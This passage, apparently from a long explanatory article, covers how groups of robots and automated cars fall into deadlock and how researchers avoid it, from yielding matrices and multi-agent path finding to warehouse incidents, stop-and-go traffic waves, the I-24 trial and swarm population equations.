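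The same thing happens to three identical robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and head for goals on the far side of its centre. They all move at the same speed, so the triangle shrinks without turning until its sides are *D* long. In a laboratory test with three small Khepera robots, someone had to free them by hand.

For larger groups, Grover and colleagues describe deadlock as a balance of forces. If robot *i* is at position p_i and would like to move at velocity û_i, it is in deadlock when

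û_i + ½ Σ μ_ij(p_i − p_j) = 0,

where the sum runs over the other robots *j*. The first term pulls the robot towards its goal and the others push it away from its neighbours. The strength of each push, μ_ij, is zero unless robot *j* is exactly at the safety distance. A deadlocked robot must therefore have at least one neighbour at that distance. A larger safety distance doesn't help, as the robots then just stall further apart. The number of arrangements in which a group can stall grows combinatorially with the number of robots, which makes it impractical to list them all and program a way out of each.

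### Getting out, or never getting in

A common remedy is to add a small random push to each robot's command. This often works, but Grover and colleagues object that nothing prevents the robots from getting stuck again. At the safety distance, the constraint only forbids robots from moving closer, so two stalled robots can still circle each other. Grover and colleagues use this geometry to design a decentralised controller for leaving the deadlock, and they prove that it takes the robots safely to their goals. They demonstrated it with two and three robots in simulation, and on real Khepera robots. The controller takes robots off their planned paths, so they need free space around them.

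Other methods try to prevent a stall by making the robots arrive at different times. Chandra and colleagues measure the angle between the line joining two robots and their relative velocity. An angle near zero means the robots are on course to reach the same place at the same time. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) uses the same measure, checks it before every movement and reacts when it falls below 0.3. In both methods, one robot then speeds up relative to the other, and both stay on their paths. The derivation assumes that one robot is already slightly faster, which determines which robot should go first.

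### A central controller with a yielding matrix

Rostomyan and colleagues leave the choice to the designer. In their model, robots drive along straight warehouse corridors that meet in a conflict zone, and a central controller sets how hard each one accelerates or brakes. Only one robot may be in the zone at a time. The size of the zone depends on the robots' speeds because it includes a robot's stopping distance.

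Like other filters, the controller stays close to the accelerations that the robots would choose by themselves. But it also adds a cost that depends on a table of numbers, the yielding matrix, with an entry *q*_ij for each ordered pair of robots. If the accelerations of two robots are u₁ and u₂, and u_min is their hardest braking, which is a negative number, the extra cost is, up to a constant,

(*q*₁₂ + *q*₂₁)u₁u₂ + u_min(*q*₁₂ − *q*₂₁)(u₁ − u₂).

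Swapping the robots leaves the first term unchanged, so only the second term can favour one of them. If *q*₁₂ is larger than *q*₂₁, the factor in front of (u₁ − u₂) is negative, so the cost falls when robot 1 accelerates harder than robot 2, and robot 2 yields. The matrix's name is slightly confusing, because the robot with the larger entry goes first.

In the team's first simulation, the yielding matrix has entries 2 and 1, the hardest braking is 3.4 m/s², and following the robots' own preferences gets 90% of the weight in the controller's objective. If both robots prefer the same acceleration and no limit is active, the controller gives robot 1 about 0.45 m/s² more than robot 2. The matrix therefore separates the robots before a collision threatens. The usual way to give a robot priority is to put a higher weight on its own preferences, which has no effect until a collision threatens because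 until then every robot can have exactly what it prefers.

The proof that deadlock cannot occur needs two conditions. Each robot's controller must command it to accelerate whenever all the robots are stationary, and at least one robot *k* must have priority over every other robot, so that *q*_kj is positive and larger than *q*_jk for every *j*. Suppose that all the robots have stopped before the zone. With every speed at zero, the safety constraint no longer depends on the accelerations, so only the costs and the motor limits determine them. Robot *k* then has a positive acceleration unless another robot is already accelerating. In either case a robot moves, which contradicts the assumption of deadlock.

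This neat argument is narrower than it looks. Rostomyan and colleagues count a standstill as deadlock only if no robot has cleared the zone yet. Once robot *k* has gone through, the remaining robots need a new leader, so a designer would presumably rank all of them. The proof also rules out only a standstill, not livelock.

The simulations had two robots, although the proof covers any number. Both started from rest 30 m from the centre of the zone and aimed for 3 m/s. One slowed near the zone while the other went through, and swapping the matrix entries reversed the order. When the team made the cost of yielding count for 90% instead of 10%, the robots separated much sooner, but the one that yielded took longer to get through. The controller averaged 1.4 milliseconds per decision on a laptop.

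The matrix sets only a preferred order, so the order can change if something goes wrong. In one test, the robot with priority failed and made an emergency stop 10 m before the centre, and the other robot went first instead of waiting. If a robot breaks down inside the zone, the other stops safely at the edge but has to wait until someone removes the broken robot.

### Making indecision unstable

*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) describes a method that uses no central computer, messages or ranks. Each robot keeps to its own planned path and changes only its speed. To detect a conflict, it extends its own direction of travel and its neighbour's until the two lines cross. It then finds the stretch of each line that lies within the safety distance of the other line. The robots are in conflict if,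 at their current speeds, they would be on these stretches at the same time.

If the lines cross at an angle *θ*, each stretch reaches *D*/sin *θ* to either side of the crossing. With a safety distance *D* of 0.7 m, that is 0.7 m at a right angle and 4 m at 10 degrees. The distance is infinite in a head-on meeting, which the method does not cover, so the robot has to request a new path from its route planner.

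From its conflicts, robot *i* calculates a number E_i, its conflict evidence:

E_i = Σ P_ij W_ij G_ij.

P_ij is the severity of the conflict with robot *j*, between 0 and 1. W_ij is the share of attention that this conflict gets among all the interactions robot *i* senses, and the shares add up to 1. G_ij is tanh(*k*(t_j − t_i)), where t_i and t_j are the times at which the two robots would enter their stretches and *k* sets how sensitive the robot is to the difference. G_ij is positive if robot *i* would enter first, negative if robot *j* would, and zero in a tie.

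The robot's decision state *z*_i is positive when it should speed up and negative when it should slow down. It changes according to

*τ* d*z*_i/d*t* = −*ρz*_i + tanh(*α*_iE_i).

The first term on the right makes old decisions fade at a rate set by *ρ*, and the second pushes the decision in the direction of the evidence. The time constant *τ* sets how quickly this happens. The factor *α*_i, called attention, has its own equation and grows with *z*_i², so a decision that has begun to form reinforces itself.

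All this would be of little use if each robot only reacted to the current arrival times. What makes it work is that the decisions change those times. Suppose robots A and B would both reach the crossing in *T* seconds, and that one unit of decision changes a robot's speed by a fraction *s*. If A's decision is slightly higher than B's, A will arrive slightly earlier, which gives A more reason to speed up and B more reason to slow down. For small differences, and if speeds follow decisions immediately, the equation becomes

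*τ* d(*z*_A − *z*_B)/d*t* = (2*αPkTs* − *ρ*)(*z*_A − *z*_B).

When the bracket is negative, differences die out and both robots continue at their normal speed. When it is positive, any difference grows until one robot is clearly ahead. For a critical conflict, the first term is 3.9, well above *ρ*, with *s* = 0.5, *T* = 3 seconds and starting values in line with the team's tuning guide (*α* = 1.55, *ρ* = 1, *P* = 0.86 and *k* = 0.97 per second). For a weak conflict with *P* = 0.05, the term is only 0.23, so the robots ignore the conflict.

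Sinhmar and colleagues call the state in which every *z*_i is zero collective indecision. This state becomes unstable once a conflict is serious, so the robots leave it, whereas two barrier-function robots on a line are drawn into their standstill. An exact tie would still last forever, as it does for the mirror-image robots at the doorway, but a little sensor noise or a slightly slower motor would break it.

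The team proves that the robots always keep the safety distance, agree on an order without cycles and clear every conflict in finite time. The same settings work for any finite number of robots, and the computation each one has to do grows only with the number of neighbours it senses. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every robot runs the method and follows its own known, smooth path.
- The robots can resolve their conflicts by changing speed, and their paths never cross at very shallow angles.
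- Tracking errors, delays and stopping distances have known limits.
- Both robots in a conflict can sense each other early enough to settle the order before either reaches the crossing.

The last of these can be demanding. The tuning guide suggests allowing for the stopping distance, the sensing delay and five times the slowest response time. For example, a car might travel at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and brake at 4 m/s², with a sensing delay of 0.2 s, a response time of 0.5 s and a safety distance of 3 m. At a right-angled crossing, it would need to detect an identical car about 60 m away, but parked vans at a street corner would often prevent this.

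The team simulated groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 32 car-like robots, with 50 random scenarios for each group size. With the new method, every robot in all 250 runs reached its goal without coming closer than 0.7 m to another. No other method achieved this. *LIVEPOINT* did next best, but its success rate fell as the groups grew. In two crowded scenarios with 15 robots, no pairs came too close under the new method. The numbers for the other methods were as follows:

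| Method | Robots swapping sides of a circle | Intersecting groups |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, a variant of reciprocal velocity obstacles | 9 | 20 |
| *LIVEPOINT* | 6 | 15 |
| Decentralised barrier functions | 16 | 41 |

These results are impressive, but the 250 runs suited the method because no two paths crossed at less than 70 degrees. Travel times also rose as the groups grew.

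The hardware test used six TurtleBot3 robots on straight routes at about 0.2 m/s. They exchanged no messages, but a motion-capture system supplied their positions, so the test did not show whether their own sensors were good enough. The robots swapped places across a circle twice, and each robot's starting position differed by only 0.8 to 2.5 cm between the two runs. One robot went first in one run and last in the other. A designer can therefore be confident that this group will get through but cannot predict the order, which matters if one robot is carrying something urgent.

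### What would have cleared the street in Austin

The yielding matrix needs a central computer that receives every robot's position and speed and has the authority to command all of them. This is realistic in a warehouse with one owner, but Waymo, Zoox and Tesla would have had to hand over control of their cars to a common system. The method of Sinhmar and colleagues needs no central computer and no communication, but all three companies would have had to install the same controller. Sinhmar and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave groups with different controllers to future work. The escape controller of Grover and colleagues also runs on each robot separately, but their analysis assumes that all the robots use the same kind of filter.

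Even with a single owner, none of these methods would have been enough. When two cars meet head-on in a lane too narrow for both, one has to back out. They cannot take turns by changing speed, because whichever goes first would run into the other. The robots in Rostomyan and colleagues' model cannot reverse, because the controller keeps their speeds at zero or above. Sinhmar and colleagues leave head-on meetings to the route planner, and two cars cannot circle each other between rows of parked cars.

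A car can sometimes end such a standoff alone by reversing far enough and staying back. When a Tesla and a Waymo met earlier at a narrow opening in Austin, the Tesla gave way after about five minutes, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*. Viewers guessed that a remote operator had stepped in, but the article does not confirm this. Backing out works whatever software the other car runs, as long as that car then drives on. It fails if both cars back out, or if a third is in the way, as may have happened in October. To avoid that, the companies would need a shared right-of-way rule that determines which car reverses and how far.

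## Central planning of a fleet's movements

A company that owns every robot on a floor can prevent standoffs like the ones in Austin by having one computer plan all the routes, with timings, before the robots set off. Researchers call this problem multi-agent path finding. The standard version has four ingredients:

- a map made of points and of links between neighbouring points
- a different start and a different goal for each robot
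- time that advances in equal steps, in each of which a robot moves to a neighbouring point or waits
- a ban on conflicts, which means that two robots may not be at the same point at the same step or swap places along a link.

Without the ban on swapping points, a plan could have two robots pass through each other in a corridor, because they would never be at the same point at the same step. Some planners let a robot enter a point in the same step in which another leaves it, and others don't. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), which collects the standard definitions, calls this a following conflict.

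In theory, a plan that meets these conditions gives the group both safety and liveness. Planners also try to make the plan efficient. They usually measure this by the sum of costs, which is the number of steps each robot needs to reach its goal and stay there, added up over the fleet.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

Finding some plan is fairly easy if robots move one at a time into empty points. A computer can find one, or show that none exists, in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the map's size. But the plan may be very long. Geft (2026) notes in *Hardness of Multi-Agent Path Finding on Trees* that the number of moves can grow with the cube of the number of points.

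Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every map unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (2015) proves that the problem is NP-hard for four measures of a plan: the total arrival time, the arrival time of the last robot, the total distance and the longest distance. It also shows that, for any two of these measures, in some cases no plan is best on both.

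Geft proves that finding an optimal plan is NP-hard even on a simple map with one junction and several dead-end aisles leading off it. A robot at the back of an aisle can't leave until those in front have left, and the junction lets only one through at a time, so the planner has to find the best order for the robots to leave. The problem is hard because each robot has its own goal. If any robot may go to any goal, efficient algorithms exist, but dividing the robots into two teams with separate goals is enough to make the problem NP-hard. A warehouse may be able to use these algorithms for its empty robots, which are interchangeable until they pick up a particular shelf.

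### Conflict-based search in a corridor with one bay

On a grid, a robot has up to five options at each step, so *n* robots have up to 5ⁿ joint moves, as *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) points out. For ten robots, that is nearly 10 million. Conflict-based search avoids most of this work by planning for each robot separately until two of them get in each other's way. Combrink, Roselli and Fabian (2026), in *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding*, describe the procedure, which goes as follows:

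1. Find the shortest route for each robot as if it were alone.
2. Take the cheapest candidate plan and look for a conflict. If there is none, this is the best plan.
3. Otherwise, make two copies of the candidate. In each copy, forbid one of the two robots from being at that point, or using that link, at that step, and find a new route for that robot only.
4. Return to step 2.

Suppose a corridor has three points, L, M and R, with a side bay S next to M. Robot A has to get from L to R, and robot B from R to L. Each would need two steps alone, so the first candidate plan has four steps in total. The first conflict is that both robots are at M at step 1. Each of the two copies of the plan therefore gets one new constraint, either that A may not be at M at step 1 or that B may not.

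In the copy that constrains B, B waits at R for one step, which raises the robots' combined total to 5 steps. A now moves from M to R just as B moves from R to M, so the search splits again, and one of the new copies forbids A from making that move at that step. A's shortest remaining routes take three steps, for a combined total of 6, but all of them put A at M at step 2, when B is there. After another split, one copy forbids that too, so A needs four steps. One of its four-step routes uses the bay.

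| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot A** | L | M | S | M | R |
| **Robot B** | R | R | M | L | L |

This plan has no conflicts and a cost of 7. No conflict-free plan has a lower cost, because the search always continues with the lowest-cost candidate and has already rejected every candidate below 7. The mirror-image plan, with B in the bay, has the same cost.

Even with two robots and four points, the search has to reject seven candidates: one that costs 4, two that cost 5 and four that cost 6. Each constraint covers only one point or link at one step, so a robot can often avoid it by waiting a little longer, which leads to the next conflict. Combrink and colleagues note that long corridors are particularly difficult for such searches. Some versions save work by recognising conflicts that are really the same encounter, as in *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent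 Path Finding Search* (2021). According to Combrink and colleagues, such improvements let planners find optimal plans for the low hundreds of robots and suboptimal plans for thousands.

### Faster methods that rank the robots

Prioritised planning plans for the robots one by one, in order of priority. Each robot treats the routes of those ranked above it as moving obstacles. This is fast because the computer never reconsiders a route, but it can miss plans that exist. In the corridor, if A comes first, it takes its shortest route and is at R from step 2 onwards. B then has no legal route, because it can neither stay at R nor get past A. If B comes first, A is stuck in the same way, even though the plan in the table works for both robots.

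Priority inheritance with backtracking, or PIBT, plans only one step ahead. The robots choose in order of priority, and each takes the free point closest to its goal. If a robot that has not yet moved is standing there, it inherits the higher priority and has to move first. If it can't, the first robot tries its next-best option. In the corridor, A moves to M and then tries to move to R. B inherits A's priority but has nowhere to go, so A stays at M and B stays at R, and this repeats at every later step. PIBT alone often ends in deadlock or livelock, according to *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025).

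LaCAM adds a search to PIBT. It treats the positions of all the robots as one state and uses PIBT to generate a single next state instead of listing all 5ⁿ. When that state doesn't lead to a solution, LaCAM returns to an earlier state and fixes the next moves of some robots, so that PIBT generates a different one. A later version also has a rule for head-on meetings like the one in the corridor, in which the two robots swap places using a nearby branch in the map (*Goal-Branching LaCAM* (2026)).

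These faster methods typically produce longer journeys. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) compares planning methods on simulated warehouse vehicles that need time to turn, speed up and brake. With ten seconds to plan, prioritised planning typically planned for about 50 to 100 vehicles, whereas LaCAM with PIBT planned for several hundred on most maps, usually within a few seconds. But when prioritised planning succeeded, its plans typically had a lower sum of costs. LaCAM's success rate also fell on maps dominated by long corridors one vehicle wide.

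### What happens when one robot is late

A plan with exact times assumes that every robot keeps to them. Suppose each step in the corridor takes a second and A gets stuck at M for three seconds on its way to the bay. If B follows the timetable, it drives into A.

Sensors and brakes would prevent that collision, but the plan can still fail. Suppose instead that A is late leaving L, and B finds M empty and drives in on time. Now B needs L, where A is standing, and A needs M, where B is standing. The robots are deadlocked, even though the plan was correct and both acted safely.

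The remedy is to keep the order from the plan and drop the times. A central server stores the order in an action dependency graph, a record of which moves must finish before which others may start. For the corridor, it needs two entries:

- B may start moving from R to M only after A has finished moving from M to S.
- A may start moving from S to M only after B has finished moving from M to L.

B now waits at R, however late A is. No entry in the record makes a move wait for one from a later step of the plan, so robots could end up waiting for one another in a circle only if a ring of them were due to move into one another's places in the same step. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) states that the record keeps the robots safe under any finite delay, provided that the plan contains no such ring. If A breaks down at M for good,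 B waits forever, so the group stays safe but loses liveness. The method also needs the server to keep running and, in a mixed fleet, messages that every make of robot can use.

The record makes robots wait even when none of them is late. In the table, B enters M in the same step that A leaves it. Under the record, B has to wait until A has gone, and A later has to wait for B, so the sum of costs rises from 7 to 10.

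Zahrádka, Woller and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Replan?*, measured the effect of delays in 12,000 simulated runs with 5 to 25 robots on four maps. In each run, an obstacle, which could represent a person walking in, blocked one point on a robot's route for at least three seconds. The robots' combined travel time averaged 348 seconds without the obstacle and 368 seconds with it, an increase of 5.6%. The obstacle added less than 11 seconds in half the runs but more than 74 seconds in 5% of them, because robots that had to wait for the blocked one held up others in turn.

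### Changing the order or the whole plan

If a forklift is due at a crossing before a small robot but has stopped on the way, the server can let the small robot go first, so that the forklift doesn't hold up the robots behind it. *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution* (Cao, 2026) describes a system that changes the order only while neither robot has started on the shared stretch, and rejects any change that would make robots wait for one another in a circle. In simulations with random delays, including two-minute stops caused by people, 50 robots took an average of 793 seconds to finish with a fixed order and 648 seconds with a changeable one.

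Reversing the order doesn't always help. If A is stuck at L for ten seconds, sending B through M first leads to the deadlock described above. A new plan could send B into the bay instead and let A drive past. With the waiting rules in force, that would reduce the sum of costs from 30 to 26.

Zahrádka and colleagues found that making a new plan at a random moment brought almost no benefit on average, even though their planner produced optimal plans. It saved time in about 7% of runs, and the saving was occasionally close to 200 seconds. They therefore trained a small neural network to predict the saving from the delays so far. In 3,600 test runs, replanning only when the network's prediction favoured it achieved 94.6% of the savings that replanning could have provided. Even with perfect predictions, however, a new plan could recover only 29% of the lost time on average in the runs where it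 could help at all. The planner also had no information about the obstacle, which probably made new plans less useful than they would be in a warehouse where robots report what is blocking them.

### From points on a map to real floors

The standard version of the problem ignores the robots' shapes. Combrink and colleagues calculate that if one robot on a square grid enters a point while another leaves it at a right angle, their centres are only 0.71 of a grid length apart halfway through the step. On a grid with points a metre apart, round robots wider than 71 cm could therefore collide while following a plan that has no conflicts.

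They also compared the best standard plans with plans that use continuous time and take the robots' shape into account. These two changes alone reduced the sum of costs by a few per cent at most. With the additional moves they make possible, such as diagonals, it fell by at least 17% on average on open maps and 5% on narrow ones. Diagonals do not fit into equal time steps, and the standard model would not detect a collision between two robots crossing the same square on different diagonals. The standard version is therefore a reasonable simplification for a warehouse with narrow aisles, but it leads to a good deal of unnecessary travel on an open floor.

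Cao's system handles forklifts more than two metres long alongside small shelf-carrying robots. For each move, it stores a list of the points on the map that the robot's body would sweep over, so it can check for overlaps by comparing lists instead of computing the geometry each time. In 10,000 planning problems with 2 to 20 robots, the planning algorithm LaCAM solved 90% within half a second using the lists and 23% using exact geometry.

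The system also looks a limited number of moves ahead to find groups of robots that would end up waiting for one another in a circle. It plans the routes within each group together and each remaining robot's route separately, which avoids planning for the whole fleet at once. In a simulated fleet of 300, the groups rarely had more than 20 robots.

### Fleets in operation

Cao tested the system for three days in a working warehouse, where 100 robots completed about 30,000 tasks. The computer updated the plan every ten seconds, and finding the routes took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds each time. Cao reports no collisions or deadlocks. The warehouse test included no rival system, so the evidence that this one is better comes from the simulation with 300 robots, where it mostly completed 40 to 55 tasks a minute. A rival that relied on local rules for giving way peaked at about 35 tasks a minute. It began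 to fail after 30 hours, too late for a one-day test to detect, and had almost stopped by hour 42 because deadlocks had built up.

These fleets are small compared with those in research on simplified robots, where methods like PIBT can plan for tens of thousands of robots within seconds, according to Cao. Operators' own figures are hard to compare with either. For example, Amazon's count of more than a million robots, which 具身志 reported, covers the whole company and does not show how many robots any one planner directs.

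Failures in working fleets can be serious. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online supermarket Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots collect groceries from a storage grid. About 800 staff left the building, and 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters did not have the fire under control until 2.17 the next morning (London Fire Brigade, *Warehouse fire*, 2021). Customers' orders were cancelled (Bateman, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, 2021).

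Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots and puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid, with no injuries. Ocado did not explain why the robots collided. The cause could have been the plan, the way the robots carried it out or a mechanical fault, and a planner's guarantee covers only the plan. Ocado credits its fire containment measures, many of which it had introduced after a 2019 safety review, with limiting the damage.

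On 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocking a pavement. Coco blamed a "deployment error" that made several robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The video spread widely, and residents of the Lincoln Park neighbourhood complained that robots were obstructing space pedestrians need (CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral*).

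Coco has not said how its robots choose a new route. But if several robots start from the same place and each looks for the shortest way round the same obstacle, they will tend to pick the same route. To counter this, Cao's system counts how many planned routes use each link and penalises busy links, most heavily those that carry traffic in both directions. A robot may then take a longer route because others are already using the short one. On a pavement, such a planner would also have to allow for pedestrians, whose routes are unknown.

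## Group effects that no single robot was programmed to produce

The two robots at the doorway each have a rule for yielding, and neither has a rule for standing there indefinitely. Their standstill is an example of emergence, the appearance of a pattern in a group's joint behaviour that no member shows alone and that comes from the way the members affect one another. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, express this as a formula. Let *F* be true if some behaviour meets a requirement, such as getting through the door. If π₁ to π_N are the behaviours of the individual agents and π is their joint behaviour, the group has an emergent property when

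*F*(π) ≠ *F*(π₁) and *F*(π₂) and … and *F*(π_N).

At the doorway, each robot would get through alone, so the right-hand side is true, but the pair fails.

Some definitions of emergence also require that nobody could have predicted the pattern from the parts. That would exclude many effects that matter to engineers, including the stop-and-go wave in traffic, which a short calculation can predict. Traffic waves are unwanted, but designers of robot swarms depend on emergence to get the work done.

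### How a small slowdown becomes a traffic jam

A stop-and-go wave is a patch of slow or stationary traffic that travels backwards along a road as cars join it at the back and leave it at the front. It can form without an accident or roadworks. One driver slows slightly, the next reacts a little late and has to slow more, and so on through the cars behind.

A line of cars has string stability if a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. If each car instead amplifies a change of speed by 10%, the change is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times larger after ten cars and 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times larger after twenty. When the first car slows by 1 m/s in traffic moving at 7 m/s, the twentieth car behind it nearly stops. Braking grows in the same way, so gentle braking of 1 m/s² at the front becomes 6.7 m/s² at the back, close to an emergency stop. This can happen even if every car keeps a safe distance throughout.

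The amplification depends on how a car follows the one ahead. In a common model, a car with speed *v* and a gap *s* in front accelerates at

*α*(*V*(*s*) − *v*),

where *V*(*s*) is the speed that suits the gap. The car's response time is 1/*α*, in which it makes up about 63% of the difference between the two speeds. Suppose the car aims for a fixed time gap *T*, so that *V* rises by 1/*T* for every extra metre. If the car ahead speeds up and slows down with frequency *ω* (in radians per second), the follower's swings in speed are larger by a factor *g*, where

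*g*² = (*α*/*T*)² / [(*α*/*T* − *ω*²)² + *α*²*ω*²].

This is at most 1 for every frequency only if *T* ≥ 2/*α*, which means the time gap has to be at least twice the response time. The table shows the worst case for a car with a response time of one second.

| Time gap | Amplification per car | After 10 cars | After 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 9% | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 1.5 s | 3% | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
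| 2.0 s | none | no growth | no growth |

These are roughly the three gap settings on the 2023 Nissan Rogue's adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or gap to the car ahead. The response time is an assumption, so the table does not describe the Rogue.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2020), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two makes sold in the United States. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving in which each car followed another with its adaptive cruise control on, then fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour. All seven were string unstable, meaning that changes in speed can grow as they pass back along a line of such cars. These systems can therefore be comfortable and safe for the driver and still make traffic worse for the people behind. Newer cars may do better, but buyers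 have little reason to ask about string stability, because it benefits other drivers.

Engineers can detect string instability with only two cars, which is unusual for an emergent effect. If the second car's speed varies more than the first's, a long line of such cars will produce waves.

### One controlled car on a ring road

In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) had 22 cars follow one another around a 230-metre circle with no junctions, lane changes or hills. A stop-and-go wave still formed, which showed that ordinary driving alone can cause one.

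In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated this on a 260-metre circle and tried to remove the wave by changing how a single car drove. They told the other drivers to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to catch up whenever a gap opened. In three experiments, waves appeared after 79, 55 and 161 seconds.

In experiment A, a computer kept the special car at a set speed whenever that was safe. When the car was not closing in on the one ahead, it held the set speed at gaps above 6 metres, stopped at gaps below 4.5 metres and slowed down in between. If it was closing in at 3 m/s, these limits rose to 15 and 7.5 metres. The set speed was meant to match the average speed of the traffic. The gap then opens when the car ahead speeds up and closes when it brakes, so the cars behind follow a car that hardly changes speed.

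In experiment B, a trained driver did the same by hand, at a speed that an observer calculated from the previous lap. In experiment C, a computer calculated the target speed by averaging the car's speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap. The table compares the traffic before control with the best period under control.

| | A: computer, set speed | B: trained driver | C: computer, own average |
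|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on the circle | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Traffic flow (cars per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

The one car almost certainly caused the change, because in experiments A and B the wave came back once the car returned to normal driving. In experiment B, a patient human driver got much of the benefit, so automation is not essential.

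The size of the effect is less certain. Choosing the best period makes the results look better, and the effect depends on the target speed. In experiment A, a target of 6.5 m/s reduced the flow to 1,780 cars per hour, while a target of 8 m/s was faster than the traffic and brought back a wave. In experiment C, traffic became smoother but the flow fell by 2.5%. Nobody could change lanes on the circle, whereas on a motorway other drivers may cut into the gap that the controlled car needs.

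### A hundred cars on a motorway

In November 2022, a consortium of universities and carmakers tried the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. It used 100 cars, 97 of them Nissan Rogues. Hired drivers steered them round two overlapping routes in the morning rush hour, while the team's software controlled the cars' speed. Cameras on roadside poles, 276 in all, tracked every vehicle on a stretch of about four miles.

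The control system had two layers. A central server sent each controlled car a target speed, based on reports the cars sent every second and commercial traffic data that were about three minutes old. A small computer in each car then weighed this target against what the car's sensors detected. In most cars, the computer could act only by pressing the cruise-control buttons electronically.

The software was active 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November. Waves still occurred on both days, which the team had expected with so few controlled cars. Lee and colleagues report some encouraging individual cases. On 16 November, a wave shrank when it met two active cars, grew as four inactive ones drove through it, and shrank again when it reached several more active cars. A stretch with unusually high fuel consumption also coincided with a period when all the controllers there were off.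 *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the same trial, one car driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced the swings in speed around it.

Single cases are weak evidence, because waves also grow and shrink by themselves. Members of the consortium therefore compared cars by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car. Those close behind varied less in speed and used less fuel on average than those further back. In slow traffic on 18 November, a measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 29% lower within 300 metres of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres. But cars close behind also drove more slowly on average, so the smoothing may have delayed some of them. The same pattern could also appear without any smoothing if drivers were more willing to leave the software on in calm traffic.

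Comparing whole days doesn't settle the matter, because the one day without controlled cars had bad weather and traffic varies a great deal from day to day anyway. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) uses a simulation, fitted to each day's traffic, to estimate how much congestion speed control could remove from 5.6 km of the same motorway. On eight congested days, the estimates ranged from 17% to 89%, or between half a minute and two minutes per vehicle. The days with the longest delays were not consistently the days when control could help most. A convincing field test would probably have to switch the controllers on and off at random over many days.

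### From a robot's rule to an equation for the swarm

A robot swarm consists of many simple, usually identical robots that have no leader and act on what they sense nearby or on information from their neighbours. Possible uses include searching a disaster area and monitoring pollution. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) knew of no commercial swarms when they wrote *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, though research projects had demonstrated several swarms.

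Swarm designers know what they want the group to do and have to find rules for individual robots that will produce that behaviour. Altmann and colleagues point out that designers can simulate what a set of rules does, but usually can't work backwards from a joint goal to the right individual actions. They can instead use a genetic algorithm, which tries many rules in simulation, keeps the best and varies them. Winfield and colleagues recommend a version whose results people can read.

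Another approach is to guess a rule and derive an equation for the whole group. Instead of following each robot, the designer counts how many are in each state and estimates how often they switch. Suppose *N* robots search a floor of 100 m². Each moves at 0.2 m/s and notices others in a strip half a metre wide, so it scans 0.1 m² per second. It therefore meets any particular robot with a probability of about 0.001 per second, ignoring the other robot's own movement. After a meeting, it spends ten seconds on avoidance before it resumes its search. If *S* robots are searching and *A* are avoiding others, then

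d*A*/d*t* = 0.001(*N* − 1)*S* − *A*/10.

When the numbers settle, the two terms on the right are equal. Since *S* + *A* = *N*, this gives

*S* = *N* / (1 + 0.01(*N* − 1)).

With 10 robots, about 9 are searching at any time. With 100 robots, only about 50 are searching, and with 400, about 80. The number searching never exceeds 100, however many robots the designer adds. The rule for a single robot shows none of this, but the designer can calculate it from the equation without running a simulation.

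The equation assumes that the robots are spread evenly and meet only briefly. With 400 robots on this floor, there are four per square metre, so almost every robot has a neighbour within range all the time. Real robots would hardly move, but the equation still predicts that 80 of them would be searching. It can also fail at much lower densities if the robots all return to the same charging station, because they meet far more often there than elsewhere.

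Chance is a less obvious problem. Suppose a swarm has to choose between two sites, X and Y, and each robot copies the choice of a randomly selected other robot about once a second. If a fraction *x* of a large swarm prefers X, robots switch from Y to X at a rate of (1 − *x*)*x* and from X to Y at a rate of *x*(1 − *x*). These cancel out, so

d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)*x* − *x*(1 − *x*) = 0.

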